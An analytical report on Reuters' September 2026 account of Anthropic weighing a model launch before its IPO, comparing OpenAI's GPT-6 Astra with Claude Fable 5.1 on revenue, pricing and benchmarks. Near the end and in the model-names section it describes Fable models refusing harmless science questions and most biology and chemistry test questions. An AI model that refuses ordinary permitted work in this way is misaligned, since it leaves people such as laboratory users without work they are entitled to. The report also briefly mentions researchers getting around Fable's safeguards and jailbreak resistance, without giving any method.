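# OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the model launch Anthropic considered before its IPO

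## What Reuters reported in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of its main rival, OpenAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the time, Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public.

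Wang, Hu and Vinn (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, relied on unnamed sources. Three said that Anthropic was considering the launch because of OpenAI's momentum. Only one said that Anthropic was evaluating the safety of its next model as part of the deliberations. An unstated number of "people familiar with the company's thinking" described a debate over how to balance investment in new models against profitability, at a time when rising interest rates had made investors more concerned about when profits would arrive. Two people said the IPO could slip past the US midterm elections in November. Anthropic declined to comment.

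Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a launch, that a safety evaluation was under way and that there was a debate over spending. It did not give the model's name, price or release date, or indicate whether the model would be at the top of Anthropic's range or lower down. It also did not report a decision to go ahead, so the report would still have been accurate if Anthropic had then dropped the plan.

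### How the two companies earn money from businesses

Both companies train frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time and usually the most expensive their makers sell. Businesses mainly pay for them through subscriptions, which give employees access to an app for a monthly fee, or through metered use, in which a business's own software sends requests to the model through a programming interface (API) and the business pays for the amount of text processed.

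That text is measured in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's standard price for Astra was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Suppose a company gives Astra 200,000 tokens of documents (about 150,000 words) and gets back a report of 20,000 tokens. The input costs $2 and the output $1. Another model with the same prices would cost half as much if it needed half as many tokens for the job, so a customer can't work out the cost of a finished task from the price per token alone.

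OpenAI sells Astra through its API and through its own products, directing business users to ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Astra reached Business and Pro customers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans the day after the launch.

Anthropic similarly sells Claude through its own apps, including the coding tool Claude Code, its developer platform, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subscribers can also face metered charges for its most expensive public model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in July, most paid plans covered Fable for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, and only for the first week. After that, subscribers had to buy usage credits.

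Under metered pricing, both companies earn more when customers use their models more or choose more expensive ones. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, saw a conflict of interest in this. He argued in Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that Anthropic has a reason to steer customers towards more expensive models even when cheaper ones would do, and that OpenAI does too.

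Reuters reported the size of the two businesses as annualised revenue run rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's passed $40 billion in July. A run rate of $65 billion is equivalent to about $5.4 billion of revenue a month. Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to July was much lower than $65 billion, because it brought in far less in the early months of 2026 than in July.

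### The model names

In OpenAI's model names, the number marks the generation and the word after it distinguishes one model from another, so GPT-6 Astra is a generation after GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) described Astra as the company's new flagship, with gains in software engineering, computer use and cybersecurity, and as harder than Sol to "jailbreak", or trick into bypassing its safeguards. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that OpenAI also said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. A later section covers the test results.

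Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had therefore slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Anthropic's range has more levels. Sonnet is the mid-priced line. Opus, the next line up, was the company's flagship until June 2026, and Fable sits above Opus. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

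Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Automated filters check requests to Fable 5 for dangerous uses, especially in cybersecurity, and send the blocked ones to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On its launch page, Anthropic called Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use.

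Anthropic kept releasing models through the summer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Opus 5 cost less than Fable 5 and addressed several complaints about Fable, including its refusals of harmless science questions and its absence from most subscription plans. It also reported that Opus 5 was more prone to stating false things as fact. By early September, Fable had reached version 5.1, which Constellation Research compared with Astra. The "new AI model" in the Reuters report could have been a new Fable, Opus or Sonnet. A Fable would have competed with Astra at the top of the market, while an Opus or Sonnet would have competed more on price.

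### Events up to 18 September

- April 2026: Anthropic passed OpenAI in business adoption for the first time in Ramp's data. Of the businesses using Ramp, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. These are adoption shares: they count a business that pays a supplier anything at all, however little. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) called business adoption a key metric for investors ahead of both companies' IPOs, since it usually brings in more revenue than consumer use.
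- 9 June to 1 July: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government put both under export controls, after Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.
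- 3 September: OpenAI released Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers.
- 4 September: Reuters reported that Anthropic's IPO would start later than expected.
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added that this "does not mean halting model training". On the same day *Fortune* published a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.
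- 18 September: Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model.

### The listing plans as they then stood

Before a US IPO, a company files a prospectus (form S-1) with the securities regulator, describing its finances and risks. It then markets the shares to investors and sets a price, after which trading starts. Anthropic had been expected to publish its prospectus in the second week of September. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO launch shifts toward mid-October, sources say*, reported on 4 September that Anthropic would now publish it in late September, start marketing in mid-October at the earliest, and list a few days before the midterm elections of 3 November. Some investors had said the listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. These details also came from unnamed people, who cautioned that the plans could change.

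Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi were among the banks working on Anthropic's IPO. The company was also looking to finalise a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan it could draw on, repay and draw on again. Once that was in place, analysts from the banks and elsewhere were to meet the company. Companies usually publish the prospectus a few weeks after such meetings, but one of Wang's sources expected a shorter gap because the analysts already knew Anthropic well.

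By 18 September the timetable had loosened further. Two people told Reuters that the IPO could come after the midterms, though they did not expect the elections to affect the offering much. A later Free Press Journal report, *Anthropic Eyes November IPO, Could Begin Marketing As Early As Nov 9*, also suggested an IPO after the midterms.

If IPO marketing had begun in mid-October, Anthropic would have had about four weeks from the date of the Reuters report to finish its safety evaluation, release a model and show investors some early sales. Delaying marketing until after the elections would have given it more than six weeks.

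OpenAI's position was clearer because Altman spoke on the record. On 11 September he told *Fortune* that recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked whether that meant 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026." *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also cited a June *New York Times* report that OpenAI was leaning towards moving its IPO to 2027. According to that report, a main consideration was the listing of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, whose shares jumped at first and then fell quickly. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) linked the delay to that week's safety fears. Those fears may well have decided it, but OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay for months. Either way, Anthropic would not have to compete with an OpenAI share sale for investors' money in 2026.

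### Whether Astra was the trigger

Reuters's three sources, who had some knowledge of the plan, said Anthropic was considering the launch and connected it to Astra. Their account is real evidence of the motive, since an established news agency judged them credible enough to publish. The background is better documented than the plan. Reuters cited spending data from Ramp and from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, and the data showed OpenAI gaining ground in September.

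The report warrants caution, however, because Reuters did not say whether the three sources worked at Anthropic, at one of its banks or at an investor. A banker might know that Anthropic was discussing a launch and how it would fit the IPO calendar, but know much less about why Anthropic's managers wanted it. The report quotes none of the three directly and cites no document. We can infer little from Anthropic's refusal to comment, since companies preparing an IPO have legal reasons to say as little as possible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) republishes the Reuters text, so it relies on the same three people and adds no independent confirmation.

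Anthropic's earlier releases also weaken the idea that Astra prompted the plan. The company had released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the three months before Astra appeared, so another model in the autumn would have been unsurprising anyway. If the one source on the safety evaluation was right, the next model was ready for Anthropic to test by 18 September, fifteen days after Astra's release. Developers normally need months to train and prepare a frontier model, so work on Anthropic's had almost certainly begun before Astra came out.

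Reuters reported the IPO delay one day after Astra's launch, but Wang did not describe the delay as a reaction to Astra. Wang noted that companies often adjust their IPO schedules for market conditions, regulatory reviews and other preparations.

The report therefore supports only the claim that Astra probably influenced when Anthropic would release its next model, and perhaps how urgently its managers discussed the release. It does not show that Anthropic built the model because of Astra, or that Anthropic would have waited until after the IPO if OpenAI had released nothing. Reuters reported no evidence of Anthropic's release schedule before 3 September, which would be needed to show that.

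## How investors judged the threat from Astra

The investors who spoke to Reuters in September disagreed about how much Astra mattered. Some were re-evaluating Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI tools to businesses. Others thought its lead was too large for one rival model to threaten. Investors also said the spread of cheap models that customers can run themselves could be a bigger problem for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters named none of these investors and did not say how many held each opinion.

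Many of these investors probably had money at stake. A fund that already owned Anthropic shares would gain from a high IPO price and had a reason to play Astra down, while a fund hoping to buy in the IPO would gain from a low price. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, those who thought Anthropic's lead was safe included existing investors and people who expected to buy into both companies' IPOs. People planning to own both have less reason to favour either, so their confidence in Anthropic probably deserves a little more weight.

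### The case that Anthropic needed an answer

Anthropic depends heavily on business customers. According to its prospectus, revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI has a much larger consumer business to fall back on. In May, VentureBeat (2026) put the business share of OpenAI's revenue at just over 40%.

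Anyone buying Anthropic's shares would therefore be paying largely for its standing with businesses and the expectation that companies new to AI would keep choosing Claude. If Astra weakened that expectation, investors could offer less for the shares even if Anthropic's current sales held up. Potential IPO investors were asking whether OpenAI could start to take market share, which was a reasonable question given the September figures from Ramp and OpenRouter.

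OpenAI was already gaining before Astra came out. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company's run rate rose 20% from June to July, and that the business part of it rose 32%. *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* (杨), a Chinese report, gives these figures and cites CNBC. This growth makes the worry about Anthropic's position more serious, but it means that Astra can't have started the shift.

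Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told staff in July that heavy users of Claude Code run up large bills and then look for alternatives. 赵 reported the remark in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*, along with Taylor's admission that OpenAI had once been behind in coding. Taylor was trying to encourage employees, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. But Ara Kharazian, the Ramp economist, had already written in the spring that in AI "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness". VentureBeat gave the example of Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor, and was testing OpenAI's cheaper Codex as a hedge.

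### The case that the lead was safe

Less worried investors started from the size of the two businesses. Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion was about seven times its level at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion was only about double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures meant OpenAI would have had to grow by more than 60% to catch up, even if Anthropic had stopped growing.

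The market was also growing fast enough that OpenAI could win many new customers without Anthropic's revenue falling. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the companies' combined run rate had grown from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August.

These investors also argued that large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. A bank that has built Claude into its software has to test the alternative, repeat its security and legal reviews, and rewrite the instructions and tools that its staff developed around Claude. The same investors expected the lead to pass repeatedly among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers as each released a new generation, so the best model might be a different one by the time the bank finished switching. A customer that expects Claude to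 lead again within months has little reason to begin a long migration to Astra.

Anthropic may also have been able to lose some potential customers to a rival without losing revenue, because it already had more demand than it could serve. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was short of computing capacity in May and that every plan had usage limits. This protection would have shrunk as Anthropic added capacity over the summer.

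### The case that costs and cheaper models mattered more

Investors who held this view cared less about which of the two companies was ahead than about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. These models can lower the cost of tokens and let companies build more of their own AI infrastructure. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3, which it said beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships on some tests. Already in April, some of the fastest-growing suppliers on Ramp's platform were services that sell access to cheap open models. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, was looking to use Claude less as it developed more AI of its own. A Claude model that beat Astra would not necessarily have won back customers who had decided that a cheaper model was good enough.

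Interest rates mattered because investors value a future profit at the sum that would grow to that amount if invested today. At 4% a year, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now. At 6% it is worth about $56, or 17% less. The same rise in rates reduces the present value of a profit due in two years by less than 4%. Higher rates therefore do the most harm to the value of companies whose profits are furthest in the future. Analysts at the data company PitchBook (2026) similarly based their valuation of Anthropic on long-term revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.

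Spending on new models is a large part of why those profits have not arrived. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development of future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving tokens to customers. This is an argument against racing OpenAI from one generation to the next, but a weaker one against releasing a model Anthropic had already trained, since most of the development money had already been spent and the sales were still to come.

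Later results gave these investors some support. *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元* (吕, 2026) cited an August forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would earn more than $1 billion before interest and tax in the third quarter. Anthropic instead went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though quarterly revenue grew by nearly half to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributed the swing to short-term purchases of computing capacity.

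### Whether the two run rates are comparable

The $65 billion figure reached the public through leaks. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on one unnamed person. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, had warned in April that leaked revenue numbers seldom hold up once a company goes public, but Anthropic's leaked quarterly figures did. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), citing documents seen by Bloomberg, gave $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second, a little over $16.2 billion in total. The prospectus later gave $16.28 billion for the half-year. This match does not confirm the run rate, but it makes the $65 billion figure easier to believe.

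OpenAI and Anthropic annualise their sales in nearly the same way. Both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12 instead, as The Decoder reported. They differ more in how they count sales made through cloud companies. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's cut as an expense. If a customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI records only the $20 it receives.

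US accounting rules allow both treatments. The choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal for sales on Azure. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

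Two adjustments would put the companies on the same footing, each based on an estimate from an unnamed source. Counting only the revenue Anthropic keeps would cut its run rate by 6–10%, a person familiar with its finances told Axios, and leave it $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI. Albergotti's source estimated in April that counting OpenAI's cloud sales in full would raise its figure by up to $8 billion, which would narrow the July gap from $25 billion to as little as $17 billion.

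OpenAI's run rate was only around $25 billion when that source gave the $8 billion estimate. If its cloud sales had since grown in line with the rest of its business, the increase would be nearer $13 billion and Anthropic's lead about $12 billion. In April, when the companies were closer together, the ranking depended on the accounting. By the end of July, Anthropic was ahead on any of these counts, though perhaps by only half as much as the headline figures implied.

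### How far slow replacement protects a supplier

Long contracts for fixed amounts give an established supplier the most protection, but few of Anthropic's customers had signed them. Its prospectus, which investors did not have in September, disclosed that much of its revenue lacked long-term commitments and that many customers could cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of undelivered contracted sales, equal to about two months of revenue at July's run rate.

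Under metered pricing, a customer can spend less with Anthropic without leaving it. A business that has approved both suppliers can keep its Claude account, send its next project to Astra and later move existing work across. Anthropic probably grew in much the same way. Over the year to April, the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic roughly quadrupled and OpenAI lost its lead, even though the share paying OpenAI hardly changed. Many of these businesses had presumably added Claude without dropping ChatGPT.

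Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, concluded from Ramp's summer data that companies regularly switch suppliers after new releases. But Kitson noted that the sample leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express. The more confident investors had in mind these large corporations, which may well switch more slowly than the technology firms that make up much of Ramp's sample.

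Anthropic's third-quarter revenue fits the idea that its existing business was safer than its growth. The quarter's $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the run rate the company had passed by the end of July. Customers did not leave in large numbers, but growth must have slowed sharply after a rise of 38% between May and July. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited Fable's data-retention rules, users' dislike of recent Opus models, and Astra's quality as reasons for the slowdown. He also mentioned claims that business use dips in the summer. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter, so it can account for only part of the slowdown.

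A slowdown in new spending was dangerous for Anthropic because it had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and would have to pay for much of it however little its customers used. The company had been offering business customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, evidently because its managers did not want to depend on customers being slow to leave.

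### What changing leadership implies for a launch

If each new generation of models puts a different company ahead, Astra's lead and that of any Claude model released in response would both have been temporary. Investors who believed this had little reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares just because it had taken the lead in the month of its IPO. A launch could raise the share price only by attracting less patient buyers or by reassuring doubters that Anthropic could still produce a leading model.

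A short lead may still be enough for an IPO, because the company and its banks set the price only once. A two-month lead could last through the whole marketing period. The commercial benefit might fade by the spring, but Anthropic would keep the money it had raised, and investors who had paid extra for the lead would bear the loss.

Investors who expected the lead to keep changing hands were the least worried, but even they were counting on Anthropic to release a new model at some point, since it could regain the lead only with something better than Astra. They disputed that the launch was urgent. They reasoned that Anthropic could finish its safety evaluation and release the model when it was ready, before or after the IPO.

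### The facts in dispute

The disagreement was partly about quality. To threaten Anthropic in the way some investors feared, Astra had to be better than Fable at the work businesses pay for, and by enough to justify its cost. A narrow lead on a few tests would not have been a good reason for Anthropic to rush its response.

Investors also disagreed about whether customers were moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. Many businesses try a new model in its first weeks, but Anthropic loses revenue only if they then spend less on Claude or give OpenAI projects that Claude would otherwise have won. Evidence from large companies would matter most, because the argument that customers replace models slowly was about them.

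Launching a stronger model could help Anthropic only if businesses were willing to pay for it. If most were content with a cheaper model, a better Fable would have added little revenue, and cutting prices or releasing a more efficient Opus would have been more useful.

It was unclear how much the threat from Astra would change what investors paid for the shares. Investors who valued Anthropic on its position among business customers that autumn had reason to care about Astra, but those who valued it on profits in 2030 would have cared more about margins and the cost of computing.

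## Whether Astra was the stronger model

When Reuters published its report on 18 September, independent testers rated Astra about level overall with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was better at maths and routine office workflows, while Fable 5.1 was better at some long projects and, on one measure, at software engineering. They differed more in cost. The price per token was the same, but Astra needed far fewer tokens, so a typical test task cost less than half as much as with Fable 5.1.

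### What customers could buy

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra came out. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was better than June's Fable 5 at coding and multi-step office work, and that it cost the same, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI then set the same prices for Astra, two and a half times what it was charging for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), a post on a widely read programming blog, called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor".

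Two models with the same list prices can still cost different amounts to run, even for the same number of tokens. An AI agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and both companies charge less for text the model has recently processed, known as cached input. OpenAI took 90% off its input price for cached text. Anthropic cut its existing rate for cached text by 75% when it released Fable 5.1, according to TechSpot.

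OpenAI released Astra in phases, starting with organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It also left Astra switched off in enterprise accounts until an administrator enabled it. Some of the customers that mattered most to Anthropic's investors may therefore have barely tried Astra by 18 September.

The "critical" cybersecurity rating also affected what customers received. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability without its production safeguards, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version on sale would review and patch code but would not write such attacks. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT a user might have to approve the next step, while in the API the task would stop, which is inconvenient for businesses running jobs unattended.

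### OpenAI's comparison with Fable 5.1

Seventeen rows of the results table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, give scores for both Astra and Fable 5.1, and Astra did better in fifteen. The selection below includes the two that Fable 5.1 won, one of which is the overall index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
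|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Complete workflows in finance, sales, HR and other departments, using simulated business applications | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish technical jobs by typing commands into a computer's terminal | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve unpublished, research-level maths problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions, with aids such as web search | 57.2% | 65.0% |
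| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | Do well across a weighted mix of tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work | 61.2 | 65.7 |

The AutomationBench result is the most relevant to businesses and the best supported. Artificial Analysis ran 657 tasks that Zapier, the automation company that made the benchmark, had kept private. Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%, so both failed most of them. The gap between the models is almost the same as in OpenAI's table.

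Astra's lead is much smaller on Terminal-Bench. The test has 66 tasks, each worth about 1.5 percentage points, and in OpenAI's figures Astra leads by only one or two tasks. When Artificial Analysis ran every task three times, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. Astra was probably better at this kind of work, though the size of its lead depended on who ran the test.

The wide FrontierMath lead matters to few businesses, since hardly any pay for research mathematics. OpenAI also funded the test's development, as Fortune (2025) reported.

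Results for ordinary programming were mixed. On FrontierCode, which scores the quality of the code a model writes, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by one to two points but scored slightly below the older Fable 5, even though OpenAI had given Astra extra instructions on writing clean code. On DeepSWE, another coding test, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 67.4% for Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis measured Astra at only 68%, below Sol's 72%.

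OpenAI called Astra the world's best model for computer use, the ability it advertised most heavily. Computer use means operating ordinary software by clicking and typing as a person would. The table has no Fable 5.1 scores for that category. The closest comparison is with Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5, which Astra narrowly beat on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop tasks, by 72.6% to 70.2%.

### How reliable the published scores were

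OpenAI changed some of these numbers after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Fable 5.1's reported FrontierMath score had dropped from 87.8% to 78% within three hours. For a few hours, this made Astra's lead on the test look twice as large as it does now. The score was listed as 83% the next day, and OpenAI later restored the original figure. OpenAI also changed Astra's published rate of false statements on an internal test from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

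OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, agreed that late adjustments are normal. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious and pointed to "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under different conditions to get a higher score. The evidence for deliberate manipulation is weak, because some of the edits raised Anthropic's scores and OpenAI reversed several that had favored Astra.

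If OpenAI's explanation is right and scores vary by a few points between runs, Astra's leads over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode in OpenAI's table could be due to chance. Its ten-point leads on AutomationBench and FrontierMath are too large for such variation to explain.

### The overall rankings

On launch day, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. By 9 September, six days later, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first at 53. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis had revised the index twice. The second revision adopted a harder version of Terminal-Bench and replaced a test of banking support with AutomationBench. Astra beat Fable 5.1 on both new tests and had done worse than Sol on banking support, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

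Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes for a later version and was bringing them forward. It wanted harder tasks and more private questions, which developers can't train their models on. Those are good reasons, and the revised index is probably the better guide to business use. But a ranking that moves five points when the test mix changes can't show that either model was generally better.

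Epoch AI rated Astra slightly ahead on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. An index score means little by itself, but Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts it into an expected score on that benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Astra at 169, but comparing that later figure with the earlier 164 for Fable 5.1 would exaggerate the gap.

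In Lee's separate scores by subject, Astra set a record of 170 in maths but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis scored both at 62 on its index of coding agents, with Astra running in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. These results suggest that Astra had at most caught up with Fable 5.1 in coding, and coding tools were central to Anthropic's sales to businesses.

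### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The most striking result in OpenAI's announcement was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve, and has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Its score depends on whether it wins and how few actions it takes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in another. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves.

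The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only its written notes from one request to the next. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's API. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The other, compaction, condenses the earlier part of a conversation when the conversation gets too long. Astra can then build on its previous thinking instead of reconstructing it from notes. This raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the run from $26,098 to $18,817. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

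Any developer can switch on the two features, so the higher score is closer to what a customer building on OpenAI's API would get. The lower score is the right one for comparing companies. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 that came from the standard harness. When all three models used that harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Opus 5, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July, when Sol was its best model, so it knew how much the setup mattered.

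A good harness also helps Anthropic's models. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, scored 99.95% by running Opus 5 in its own harness. ARC Prize had published no result for Fable 5 when Astra came out, and OpenAI's table has none for Fable 5.1, so the benchmark can't show which company's top model was better. An investor who judged the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic by the scores of 99.9% and 30.2% would have badly overestimated it.

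ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do but said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, Axios reported. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most business work.

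### Token efficiency and the cost of a task

In a hypothetical example, one model writes 100,000 output tokens to finish a job, which costs $5 at $50 per million. A second model at the same price needs 40% fewer tokens, or 60,000, so it costs $3, which is also 40% less. If both models must first read the same 200,000 tokens of documents at $10 per million, each bill rises by $2, to $7 and $5, and the saving falls to 29%.

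Artificial Analysis measured a larger difference than the one in this example. On the revised Intelligence Index, the two models got the same score at their highest effort settings, but Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task, 65% fewer than Fable 5.1's 78,000. The average task cost $3.26 with Astra, 57% less than the $7.63 with Fable 5.1. At list prices, the output tokens alone cost about $1.35 per task for Astra and $3.90 for Fable 5.1, and the text the models had to read presumably accounts for most of the rest.

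A company running 10,000 tasks of this kind a month would pay about $33,000 for Astra and $76,000 for Fable 5.1. The gap was proportionally smaller on the coding index, where Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

These costs apply only to one set of tests. On a newer version of the index in November, Astra averaged $6.24 per task, nearly double the September figure, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra was cheaper than Fable 5.1, but in September it cost about 60% more per task than Sol, another OpenAI model.

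### Differences a business buyer would notice

Businesses that wanted to automate routine processes across several applications had the clearest reason to choose Astra, because it completed more of the workflows and cost less. Any heavy user would also notice the saving, even if they found the two models equally good. A two-point difference on Epoch's index would be much harder to notice.

Buyers with long, open-ended projects had better reasons to stay with Fable 5.1. It scored higher than Astra on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. On GDPval-AA, which covers practical tasks from 44 occupations, Astra did worse than Sol. Astra averaged 24 turns per task, while Fable 5.1 averaged 60. Stopping sooner made Astra cheap and may have hurt its results on tasks that need sustained work, though Artificial Analysis did not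 establish that it caused the lower GDPval-AA score.

Office staff also notice at once how finished documents look. OpenAI promoted Astra as its best model for well-designed slides, but Artificial Analysis rated the presentation of its work below Sol's. However, when Astra couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. That rate is still high for a business that can't check every answer.

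For drug and biotechnology companies, refusals could matter more than any of these scores. According to a footnote in a later version of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. Astra answered enough to score 60.3% on one of the tests, LifeSciBench. A laboratory whose ordinary questions set off Anthropic's filters would have had a strong reason to try Astra.

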